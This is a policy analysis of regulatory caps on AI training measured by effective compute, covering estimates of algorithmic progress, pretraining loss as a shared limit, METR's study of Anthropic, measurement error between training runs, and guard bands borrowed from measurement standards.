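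If public estimates of compute have been too high, some of the outside studies are biased too. In the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, overestimating a model's compute makes its algorithms look worse than they are. If the estimate were right for one model and three times too high for another released two years later, the yearly efficiency multiplier would come out too low by a factor of about 1.7. If both estimates were too high by the same factor, the errors would cancel.

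Pachocki had emphasised compute more strongly in September, when he wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that increasing computational power drives progress in machine intelligence and that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to accompany access to compute. He sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made in the course of scaling. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

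The two views are compatible if laboratories use more and more compute for experiments while their final training runs grow slowly. Researchers find better algorithms through the experiments and use them in the final runs. A count of operations in the final run would then exclude most of the compute behind a model's improvement, and the efficiency multiplier would have to account for the difference.

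### Loss as a shared limit

Pachocki also wants to use loss to pace development. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and then set the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is developing a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

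He concedes that he doesn't know which capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects current methods of auditing models to become less reliable in that range. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss.

A laboratory's scaling curve determines how far it is from such a limit. With the same invented constants as before, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 takes between 2.3 and 38 times as much effective compute. A laboratory under a fourfold cap might therefore reach Pachocki's range with its next model, or only after several more.

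A common limit would also have to use the same unit for every laboratory. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizers use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. In an invented example, one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, for a total of 200. Another splits it into 320 tokens with an average loss of 0.66, for a total of about 211. The second model has the lower loss per token but predicts the passage slightly worse. Defenders of OpenAI's post replied that the post had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. Dividing each total by the number of characters in the passage would correct for the difference in tokenizers, and Ivanov normalised his own figures to remove this effect.

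Deliberate manipulation is harder to correct. Ivanov describes a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing it, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. A laboratory would more likely use a subtler method. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under Davidmanheim's post, expects that developers could easily raise loss while barely harming the capabilities they care about. Davidmanheim agrees that a developer could sabotage its score on a given dataset, but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate.

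Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to basing a limit on it because it misses much of what makes a model capable, developers could game it, and such a limit would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning. Lorica adds that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, and repeats an objection from Anthropic's post that laboratories could spend the time below the limit finding better ways to train models, and so be ready to make a large jump as soon as the limit rose.

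OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their index scores as 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. At roughly 2.8 points per doubling of effective compute, the 22-point difference equals an increase of more than 200 times, though this conversion is least reliable for reasoning models. Even if that estimate is far too high, o3 would have complied with any cap measured by loss and exceeded any proposed cap measured by the index.

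Ivanov estimated how fast such gains accumulate. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each base model and fitted this formula:

index score = constant + β₁ × loss of the base model + β₂ × release date

The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. The coefficient β₂, which measures how fast models improve when their loss stays the same, was 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. Models at a fixed loss therefore improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models (interval 35 to 75%).

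If the same held at the leading laboratories, stopping all improvement in loss would only about halve the speed of progress. The remaining 6.9 points a year would equal a gain of about 5.5 times in effective compute, again by the rough conversion. A laboratory that released one model a year could therefore exceed a fourfold cap measured by the index without lowering its loss.

Ivanov is far from certain that the result applies to closed models. The result describes a period when developers could improve both pretraining and post-training. If a rule stopped them from lowering loss, they would probably put more people and compute into post-training, and gains there could speed up. But post-training might also deliver less without better base models. Developers of open-weight models can also distil from stronger closed models, which a laboratory at the frontier cannot do. The sample is small,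 at 19 models, and excludes DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on Ivanov's hardware. When he restricted the sample further, for example to one laboratory's models, the estimate sometimes changed more, although 52% always stayed inside the error bars.

### What METR could not publish

METR had much better data for its study of Anthropic than a published loss curve provides. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each, and benchmark scores for internal models. METR also saw forecasts for a future model and interviewed staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews.

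METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate it had achieved between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the capability index. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

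Those figures are multiples of a slope on a logarithmic scale. If a laboratory's effective compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would grow about sixfold a year at 1.3 times the old pace, 16-fold at twice the pace, and 64-fold at three times the pace. METR's range would then include both compliance with a tenfold cap on yearly models and growth of about six times the cap.

Internal records improved the estimate. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after it. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Including other developers' models reduced it to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

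Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table describing what it had to leave out. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that METR could not publish Anthropic's own assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms, as distinct from improvements in training methods. Anthropic also did not let METR assess how the company divided research compute between capabilities and safety.

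The assessment of algorithmic progress would be among the most useful evidence for a cap on effective compute, but it might not settle the question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it. An inspector with full access would know more than the public but would still need to include a margin of error in any estimate.

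Researchers also disagree about why Anthropic sped up. METR guessed that AI's help with research caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. He illustrates this with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

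rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. Doubling labour alone would make progress 1.46 times as fast, doubling research compute alone would make it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both would make it twice as fast. If Tadepalli is right, a limit on research compute would slow algorithmic progress even if it did not restrict the size of training runs.

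nostalgebraist (2024) offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running LessWrong thread that discussed METR's report in November 2026. On this reading, the doubling of the Epoch Capabilities Index's pace in 2024 reflected an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept to their old trend until late 2025, when their pace also doubled. Each company may have had one speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic's arriving later.

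If that account is right, the field's average rate was too low for OpenAI and too high for Anthropic in the meantime. Ho and colleagues' estimate of an eight-month halving time predates both speed-ups and the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026. It may still be close to the current rate at some laboratories, but no record published so far can confirm that.

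## When the uncertainty is larger than the cap

Nobody outside a laboratory knows how fast its algorithms are improving now, so a regulator applying a cap today would have to start from the published range. How much the width of that range matters depends on the size of the cap, the time between models, and whether someone needs the efficiency multiplier to predict a step before a training run or to check one afterwards.

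### Multipliers against caps

The table below applies the first formula, 2^(months between models / halving time), to five halving times. One is Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 8 months. The other four are the ends of their preprint's 95% interval (5 and 14 months) and of the revised version's 90% interval (2 and 22 months). All calculations from these figures are this report's own, not findings of the study.

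| Halving time | Multiplier over 3 months | Over 6 months | Over 12 months | Caps that algorithms alone exceed in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 months | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | none |
| 14 months | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | none |
| 8 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 5 months | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 2 and 4 |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 8.0 | 64 | 2, 4, 6 and 10 |

Dividing a cap by the multiplier gives the factor by which a laboratory may still increase its training compute. For models 12 months apart:

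| Halving time | Cap of 2 | Cap of 4 | Cap of 6 | Cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 months | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| 14 months | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| 8 months | 0.71 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 5 months | 0.38 | 0.76 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 months | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

A value below 1 means that the laboratory would have to cut its training compute. Under a fourfold cap, it could increase its compute to 1.4 times the previous amount at the central rate. In the narrower interval, it could increase its compute to 2.2 times the previous amount at the slow end but would have to cut it by 24% at the fast end. In the wider interval, the slow end would allow an increase to 2.7 times the previous amount, and the fast end would require a cut of 94%.

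Historically, training compute grew about fourfold a year. With an eight-month halving time, that makes a yearly step of about 11 times, which is above all four caps. Even with a halving time of 22 months, a laboratory that kept to the historical pace would exceed a fourfold cap and only just meet a sixfold one. At any of the published rates, a fourfold cap on yearly models would have slowed the growth of the past decade, but the size of the slowdown depends on the rate.

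Uncertainty about the halving time matters much more for models released every year than for models released every quarter, because the halving time is in an exponent and its uncertainty compounds over the gap between models. Over three months, the multipliers at the fast and slow ends of the narrower interval differ by a factor of 1.3, and over twelve months by a factor of 2.9. For the wider interval, the factor grows from 2.6 to 44.

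Algorithmic progress alone reaches a fourfold cap after two halving times. That takes 16 months at the central estimate, 10 to 28 months across the narrower interval and 4 to 44 months across the wider one. A laboratory that releases models often would therefore rarely break the cap by accident.

### The chance of breaking a cap

The tables show what would happen at each rate, but not how likely each rate is. A rough answer comes from treating the halving time as lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the curve is centred on eight months, the chance that algorithms alone break a cap is:

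probability = Φ(ln(H* / 8) / s)

H* = months between models / log₂(cap)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. H* is the halving time at which algorithmic progress alone would exactly reach the cap, which is six months for a fourfold cap and a 12-month gap. The spread of the logarithm of the halving time, s, is 0.26 for the narrower interval and 0.73 for the wider one.

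| Cap | 12 months, narrower interval | 12 months, wider interval | 6 months, narrower interval | 6 months, wider interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 71% | 14% | 35% |
| 4 | 14% | 35% | under 1% | 9% |
| 6 | 2% | 23% | under 1% | 4% |
| 10 | under 1% | 14% | under 1% | 2% |

These chances apply to a laboratory that adds no training compute. If it doubles its compute, a fourfold cap allows only a twofold gain from algorithms, so the first row applies and the chance of a breach within a year is 94% or 71%.

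More uncertainty raises the risk of breaching the higher caps, but not of breaching a twofold cap. Algorithmic efficiency gains probably exceed twofold within a year, so a wider interval mainly adds to the chance that they stay under that cap.

The calculation assumes a constant rate of progress between the two models and leaves out post-training. It treats a confidence interval as a probability distribution over halving times, which is common practice but not strictly what such an interval means. It also centres both curves on eight months, although the midpoints of the intervals on a logarithmic scale are 6.6 months for the wider one and 8.4 months for the narrower one. Using those midpoints would raise the chance of breaking a fourfold cap within a year from 35% to 45% for the wider curve and lower it from 14% to 10% for the narrower one.

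Bias could matter more than any of these choices. If the halving time were six years, as Whitfill's first rough calculation suggested, a year of better algorithms would multiply efficiency by only 1.1, too little to break any of the caps. Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, which includes post-training, is much higher, at 10 times a year with an 80% range of 2 to 50. If that multiplier is lognormal, algorithms alone would have about a 77% chance of breaking a fourfold cap within a year and a 50% chance of breaking a tenfold cap.

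### One laboratory's next step

All of these probabilities are for a laboratory that improves at exactly the field's average pace. They are based on the assumption that every developer has equally good algorithms at a given date, which Ho has since called "clearly false".

The invented example at the start gave individual laboratories a scatter of 0.6 doublings a year around the average. Adding that scatter raises the chance of breaking a fourfold cap within a year from 14% to about 26% under the narrower interval. Under the wider interval, the chance rises only from 35% to about 38%, because uncertainty about the average is already larger than the scatter. A regulator who relied on the narrower interval would be wrong about individual laboratories nearly twice as often as expected.

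Real scatter may not follow a bell curve. Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as "punctuated", with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. A company can also release a large backlog of improvements in one model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-5.5 came at the end of a two-year research effort, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*.

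A laboratory can misjudge its next model's effective compute even when it forecasts from its own past results. As an illustration, suppose a model has a loss of 0.80, with a floor of 0 and an exponent of 0.1. The trend that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's losses before February 2026 would predict that effective compute grows about 1.15 times over the next six months, while the steeper trend since then would produce growth of about 2.8 times. With an exponent of 0.05, the figures would be 1.3 and 7.8. In that case, OpenAI could have planned a model well inside a fourfold cap and ended up at almost twice the cap.

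### Predicting a step and checking it

A legislature sets a cap before the models exist, and a laboratory chooses the size of its training run before it knows how good the model will be, so both have to predict the step. The historical intervals are relevant to these decisions, and for a legislature they may be the best evidence available.

A laboratory can get better evidence by training small pilot models with the new recipe, fitting a scaling law to them and predicting the loss of the full run. *Predict before you train* (2026) shows how well this can work for models trained on particle physics data. The researchers fitted their law to training runs of up to 3 × 10^18 operations. They then trained five more models, the largest with 113 times as much compute, and predicted their losses with an error of 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most. Language data are messier and recipes change between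 the pilots and the final run, but a laboratory that works this way does not have to guess from an eight-month average.

It can also watch the loss during training and stop early if the model is improving faster than planned. This takes some care, because developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run and the loss then drops further.

Once a new model exists, the average rate of progress no longer matters, because an inspector can measure the loss of the new model and its predecessor on the same held-out text. The inspector can then use the old recipe's scaling law to convert the two losses into a generation step, as in the comparison of GPT-4 with OpenAI's later model.

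The calculation uses only the exponent α and each model's reducible loss, the part above the floor L₀. It doesn't use the halving time or the time between the models. The result combines the effects of larger training runs and better algorithms, so the inspector doesn't have to estimate the efficiency multiplier separately. The accuracy of a compliance check depends on the loss measurements and the reference curve.

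### From loss error to compute error

Under a scaling law, reducible loss is proportional to training compute to the power −α, so compute is proportional to reducible loss to the power −1/α. A relative error e in reducible loss therefore changes the estimated compute by a factor of (1 + e)^(1/α).

With an exponent of 0.05, the power is 20. A 1% error in reducible loss becomes a factor of about 1.2 in compute (1.01^20), and a 3% error becomes a factor of about 1.8 (1.03^20). Steeper curves magnify the error less, and published exponents for language models are often larger than 0.05. Gundlach and colleagues report an exponent of 0.093 for their modern transformer. They cite an earlier study that found 0.092 to 0.106 with the same tokenizer, and the original Chinchilla work, which found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different data.

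| Exponent | Compute error from a 1% loss error | Compute error from a 3% loss error | Loss error as large as a fourfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.22 times | 1.81 times | 7.2% |
| 0.093 | 1.11 times | 1.37 times | 13.8% |
| 0.154 | 1.07 times | 1.21 times | 23.8% |

The percentages refer to reducible loss, which is smaller than the total loss a laboratory reports. If the floor accounts for three quarters of a model's loss, a 1% error in the total is a 4% error in the reducible part, which changes the estimated compute by a factor of 2.2 at an exponent of 0.05. At the same exponent, the largest prediction error in the particle physics study, 0.66% of the total, would change the estimate by a factor of about 1.3 if the floor were half the loss and about 1.7 if it were three quarters.

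### How much loss varies between identical runs

Two training runs with the same recipe end at slightly different losses because developers set the model's starting values and the order of the data at random. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 in loss across five runs of a model with 300 million parameters. Changing only the starting values, or only the order of the data, produced almost as much variation as changing both.

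Other studies found less variation between runs. *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) trained translation models of eight sizes with four random seeds each, and the standard deviation was close to 0.003 on most test sets. *Straight to Zero* (2025) repeated runs of a model with 111 million parameters and called the variation "remarkably low", except that a high, constant learning rate sometimes caused spikes in the loss from which the model did not fully recover.

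Fixing the random seed doesn't remove all the variation. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) reports that losses still differed by up to 0.0029 between repeated runs with the same nominal seed and settings. Comparisons in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) imply a larger difference of about 0.011 to 0.016 between pairs of runs of a model with 124 million parameters, but this is an average over all of training, not the spread of final losses.

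A generation step compares two models, so the variation enters twice. The table converts standard deviations of 0.003 and 0.008 into the factor by which chance alone could distort a measured step, at 95% confidence:

| Standard deviation of loss | Reducible loss | Factor with exponent 0.05 | Factor with exponent 0.093 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.003 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.008 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
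| 0.008 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

None of these factors comes near 4, but the largest exceeds 2. The same absolute variation in loss also matters more as models improve, because less reducible loss remains. Better models might vary less between runs, but the published repeat runs cover only small models. A laboratory normally trains its largest model once, so outsiders can't tell how much a second run would have differed.

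### Errors in the reference curve

The other half of the comparison is a curve forecasting how the old recipe would have performed with more compute. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains why such forecasts get worse with distance. If the curve's exponent is wrong, the error in the logarithm of loss grows with every further multiplication of compute. The equivalent error in compute is roughly the factor by which compute is extrapolated, raised to the power of the relative error in the exponent. If the exponent is off by 10%, the compute estimate is off by a factor of about 1.6 after a hundredfold extrapolation and about 4 after a millionfold one.

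Experiments confirm that long extrapolations are unreliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained many models with 4 to 34 million parameters and fitted several scaling laws to independent samples of 128 runs per size. The curves agreed well near the data but diverged farther from it because estimates of the floor varied widely.

That spread can reverse a comparison. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put the normalization layers in a transformer. When they gave each design its own floor, the design that did worse at every size they tested appeared to win eventually, but it never caught up when both designs shared one floor. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) reports a similar failure. Fitted curves predicted that one training recipe would overtake another between 4,000 and 5,000 units of compute. It did so between 200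 and 300, so the prediction was too high by a factor of at least 13.

Fitting a curve gives little indication of how uncertain its extrapolations are. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) shows that curves that match the same runs almost equally well can extrapolate very differently. It proposes finding the whole family of near-best curves and reporting the range of their predictions. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) describes the floor as fundamentally difficult to estimate. Its fits worked up to about 20 times beyond the data, and the paper suggests that errors in the estimated floor may explain where they failed.

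Poor tuning can make a scaling curve unreliable before anyone extrapolates it. Training results depend on settings such as the learning rate, and small models are especially sensitive to them. Lourie and colleagues found that the share of settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not see a scaling law at all. With 64 it appeared but was imprecise, and only with 256 did it become accurate.

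A check on one generation can avoid most of these problems because it needs no long extrapolation. The predecessor is a point on the old recipe's curve, at nearly the right scale. If the true step is 4 times, the inspector only has to extend the curve fourfold from that point. An exponent that is off by 10% then changes the result by a factor of about 1.15, instead of 1.6 or 4.

Even an error in the floor matters little if the inspector knows the local slope of the loss curve. Suppose the old model has a loss of 2.00, the true floor is 1.50 and the exponent is 0.05. A fourfold step lowers the loss to about 1.967. An inspector who put the floor at 1.40 or 1.60 and kept the same exponent would calculate a step of 3.2 or 5.7 times. But the inspector can measure the slope from runs near the old model's size, and each wrong floor would need a different exponent to match it. With those exponents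 (0.042 and 0.063), the calculated steps are 3.97 and 4.05 times, because the errors in floor and exponent almost cancel.

To measure that slope, the laboratory would have to train models with the old recipe at a few sizes not far below the predecessor's. These runs would use a noticeable share of the compute needed for a frontier training run, though developers already fit such curves when they plan a model.

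### Meaningless or enforceable

The estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains that Ho collected for Epoch AI range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, including error bars. A critic of caps can argue that these figures don't show whether a fourfold limit would halt the industry or leave it untouched, so a legislature that set the limit would be choosing it without knowing its effect.

The critic can also object to direct measurement, because effective compute depends on how much compute the old recipe would have needed to match the new model. Laboratories do not train that larger old-recipe model, so they estimate its compute from a curve they fit themselves. A laboratory under a cap would have a reason to report a steep curve, since that implies the old recipe would have needed less compute and so makes the measured step smaller.

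The most serious objection is that even a precise measurement of loss may not capture the capabilities the cap is meant to limit, so small error bars could give false confidence. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, but that evidence holds only when the pretraining data stay the same. Laboratories change their data with almost every generation, and in Patel and Han's experiments newer data saved far more compute than newer model designs. Post-training also adds capability without changing the base model's loss, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 showed.

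A defender of caps can reply that applying a rule to one model does not require knowing the field's average. The inspector compares two models on the same text, using a curve with a known point close to the answer. The laboratory has to deal with the uncertainty about the future, but it has the best information and can run pilots, plan a smaller run or stop early. Legislatures would still be unsure how much the cap would cost the industry, but they could adjust it after the first generations were measured.

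Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, present much of the practical case. They analyze an absolute limit on loss rather than a cap on each step, but both need the same measurement. They think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build one dataset for testing every frontier company. Auditors could check the training code and data for tricks that artificially raise the loss, and could train the model a little further to bring out abilities that a developer had hidden.

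Larsen and colleagues admit that the line between gaming and ordinary research may be unclear, for example if a company stops training its models purely on next-token prediction. They expect egregious cases to be discovered, after which the standard could improve. They still think a concrete metric is harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case.

Physical compute is easier to check. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every workload and the chip-hours it used. They argue that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. The 6% applies to how a company divides its chips among activities, not to the operations in one training run, but an error of 1.06 times would be negligible compared with any of the caps.

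The critic is right that historical rates cannot predict a laboratory's next step closely enough for a fourfold cap. The defender's case is stronger for pretraining loss on fixed text, where the known errors are mostly well below a factor of 2, but the defender has no comparable answer on changes in data and post-training. Larsen and colleagues themselves think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

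They also share the worry that unused algorithms would pile up under an absolute limit. A per-generation cap would release such a backlog only one step at a time, unless a government repealed the cap or a company broke it.

### When a cap fails

Whether a step is predicted or measured, the cap fails when the margin needed for error is as large as the cap. Suppose the true step could be up to k times the estimate. To be confident that the true step is below the cap, a regulator could accept only estimates up to the cap divided by k. If k is as large as the cap, the highest acceptable estimate is 1, so a laboratory could show that it complied only if its new model appeared no better than the old one.

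For the forecasts below, the margin is the multiplier at the fast end of the interval divided by the central multiplier. The index row uses the comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro. The loss row combines the variation between runs with a 10% error in the reference curve's exponent.

| How the regulator finds the step | Margin for error | Caps that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast over 12 months, wider interval | 23 times | 2, 4, 6 and 10 |
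| Forecast over 6 months, wider interval | 4.8 times | 2 and 4 |
| Forecast over 3 months, wider interval | 2.2 times | 2 |
| Forecast over 12 months, narrower interval | 1.9 times | none |
| Two scores on a capability index | about 3.5 times | 2 |
| Two losses on the same text | 1.2 to 2.5 times | 2, in the worst case |

Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. A twofold cap narrowly passes in the fourth row, but the central forecast for a year of algorithmic progress is 2.8 times, already above the cap. A fourfold cap passes in the index row, but a regulator would have to reject every estimated step above about 1.1 times. All four forecast margins would be larger if they included the variation between laboratories.

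If the estimate compares two losses on the same text, a fourfold cap would still allow an estimated step of 1.6 to 3.3 times, depending on how noisy the measurements are. We can't calculate a comparable margin for post-training because nobody has published the reference curve it requires. Developers therefore could not yet show that a model meets a cap that includes post-training gains.

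## How a regulator could set safety margins

Inspectors in many other fields who enforce limits with imperfect measurements often use a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the highest reading they will accept. If the law allows 10 milligrams of a pollutant per litre and the measurement could be off by 2, an inspector with a guard band of 2 accepts only readings up to 8. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), which advises accredited testing laboratories worldwide, describes the guard band as a safety factor.

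Errors in effective compute multiply, so a regulator would divide by an error factor instead of subtracting a margin:

highest accepted measurement = cap / error factor

Under a fourfold cap, an error factor of 2 means that a model passes only if its measured generation step is at most 2, because the true step could be twice as large. An error factor of 1.2 would allow a measured step of up to 3.3. An error factor of 5 would allow only 0.8, so a model could pass only if it measured worse than its predecessor.

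A guard band is a safety margin for errors that remain after correction. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide, assumes that the inspector has already corrected for all recognised significant systematic errors. A tokenizer that lowers the loss per token causes one such error, which the inspector should correct by calculation rather than by widening the margin.

### Unsafe steps that pass and safe steps that fail

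A wider guard band lets fewer oversized steps through but blocks more permitted ones. Suppose that 95% of measurements fall within a factor of 2 of the true step, and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance that a model passes is then:

probability of passing = Φ(ln(highest accepted measurement / true step) / 0.354)

The number 0.354 is the standard deviation of the error's logarithm, or ln 2 / 1.96. For a fourfold cap, the formula gives these chances:

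| Highest accepted measurement | True step of 2 | True step of 3 | True step of 4 | True step of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 13% | 2.5% | under 1% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 79% | 50% | 13% |
| 8 | over 99% | over 99% | 97.5% | 79% |

If the inspector accepts measurements up to 2, a sixfold step almost never passes, but half of all twofold steps fail even though they are well below the legal cap. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), another edition of the same international guide, calls the risk of accepting a bad item consumer's risk and the risk of rejecting a good one producer's risk. Under a cap on AI, the public would bear the first risk and the developer the second.

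Chemists mostly set the accepted limit inside the legal one, which IUPAC's glossary entry *guard band* calls guarded acceptance. Guarded rejection puts the accepted limit outside the legal one and suits cases where an authority accuses someone. ILAC's examples include speeding tickets, which police should issue only when highly confident that the driver was speeding. The World Anti-Doping Agency adds a margin of 1.645 times the largest acceptable standard uncertainty to its threshold. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, an athlete whose true level is exactly at the threshold then has about a 5% chance of failing.

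A developer that wants to release a model should normally face guarded acceptance, because it chose the size of the training run, holds the evidence, and can pay for better measurements. Guarded acceptance also rewards accuracy. A developer that reduced its error factor from 2 to 1.5 could pass with a measured step of 2.7 instead of 2. Under guarded rejection, a less accurate measurement would let the developer pass with a larger measured step. The anti-doping agency avoids this problem by using the same margin for every testing laboratory, regardless of accuracy.

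ILAC describes a rule with four outcomes that could let a regulator treat approvals and fines differently. With a fourfold cap and an error factor of 2, a measured step of up to 2 would be a pass, 2 to 4 a conditional pass, 4 to 8 a conditional fail, and anything higher a fail. The regulator could approve models that pass, order more measurements for conditional results, and impose fines only for a clear fail. It should agree on the details of its rule with developers before anyone measures the model, because the same reading can pass with a narrow safety margin and fail with a wide one.

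Regulators can also require accurate measurements. In one international rule that ILAC cites, the weights used to test a weighing scale may have at most a third of the error allowed in the scale. A rule for liquid meters sets the ratio at one fifth. Applied to a fourfold cap on a logarithmic scale, a ratio of one third would allow an error of about 1.6 times, and one fifth would allow about 1.3 times. Comparing two losses on the same text has an error of 1.2 to 2.5 times, which would meet both limits at the low end of that range and neither at the high end. A capability index, with an error of about 3.5 times, would meet neither.

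### Errors over many generations

A margin that is wide enough for one model may be too narrow for ten. If the errors in successive steps are independent, some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. Their combined spread on a logarithmic scale grows with the square root of the number of steps:

error factor after n steps = (error factor of one step)^√n

A consistent error compounds across steps instead of cancelling out. If every true step is 20% larger than the measured one, the true total after n steps is 1.2^n times the measured total.

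| Generations | Independent errors, factor of 1.2 each | Independent errors, factor of 2 each | Every true step 20% larger than measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 6.2 |

An inspector comparing a model with its predecessor could easily overlook a growth factor 20% higher than the recorded one. If that error recurred for ten generations, the newest model would have about six times as much effective compute as the records show.

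An error in one model's recorded loss has little lasting effect. If an inspector records a loss that is too high, that model's step looks too small, but the next step looks too large by about the same factor. The two errors offset each other only if the inspector uses the same recorded loss to measure both steps.

Developers could turn random errors into a consistent bias by choosing which estimate to submit. Suppose a laboratory fits five independent reference curves, each accurate to within a factor of 1.5, and submits the one that gives the smallest step. On average, it would understate the step by a factor of about 1.27. If it did this for ten generations, the errors would compound to a factor of about 11.

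A cumulative limit would make this harder, because it compares every new model with one reference that the developer can't change. A fourfold cap per generation would become a limit of 16 times the reference for the second model and 64 times for the third. But the inspector would have to extend the reference curve further with each generation. If the curve's exponent is off by 10%, the error is a factor of 1.15 after one fourfold step, 1.5 after three and 4 after ten. Methods that save more compute in larger runs would also count as extra growth relative to the old reference.

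Used alone, a cumulative limit would let developers save unused growth for a later model. After three twofold steps, a laboratory's third model would be at 8 times the reference. The limit for its fourth model would be 256 times the reference, so the laboratory could legally take a 32-fold step.

A regulator could avoid this by capping every step and also checking the total every three generations, before moving the reference forward. Most of the safety margin can then be applied to the total, which restricts developers less. With an error factor of 2, a limit of 64 over three generations allows a measured total of 32, or about 3.2 per step. Applying the same factor to each step separately would allow only 2 per step. However, an oversized model could be in use for two generations before the regulator found it by checking the total.

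### A default multiplier

Some developers will submit no usable evidence. For them, the regulator could assume a high efficiency multiplier and allow a lower one only with proof. The default could be Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress, including post-training, which is 10 times a year. A model trained six months after its predecessor would then get a multiplier of 3.2, and a fourfold cap would let its developer increase training compute by only about a quarter. After a full year, the default multiplier would exceed the cap even with no increase in training compute.

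A high default protects the public when evidence is missing, but it penalises small developers that improve slowly and can't afford the experiments to prove it. The default can also go out of date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, and the loss figures that Cotra and Denain analysed show another break in early 2026. A default based on an average from before these changes could have become too low without anyone noticing.

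A developer whose true multiplier is higher than the default gains by submitting nothing, so the rule would have to require developers to disclose evidence that their multipliers are higher.

Developers that do submit evidence could choose favourable reference runs. Any later improvement to the old recipe shrinks the measured step, so developers under a cap would want to tune the old recipe as well as possible. If retuning made it twice as fast, as it did for AdamW in Wen and colleagues' tests, a measured fourfold step would become twofold.

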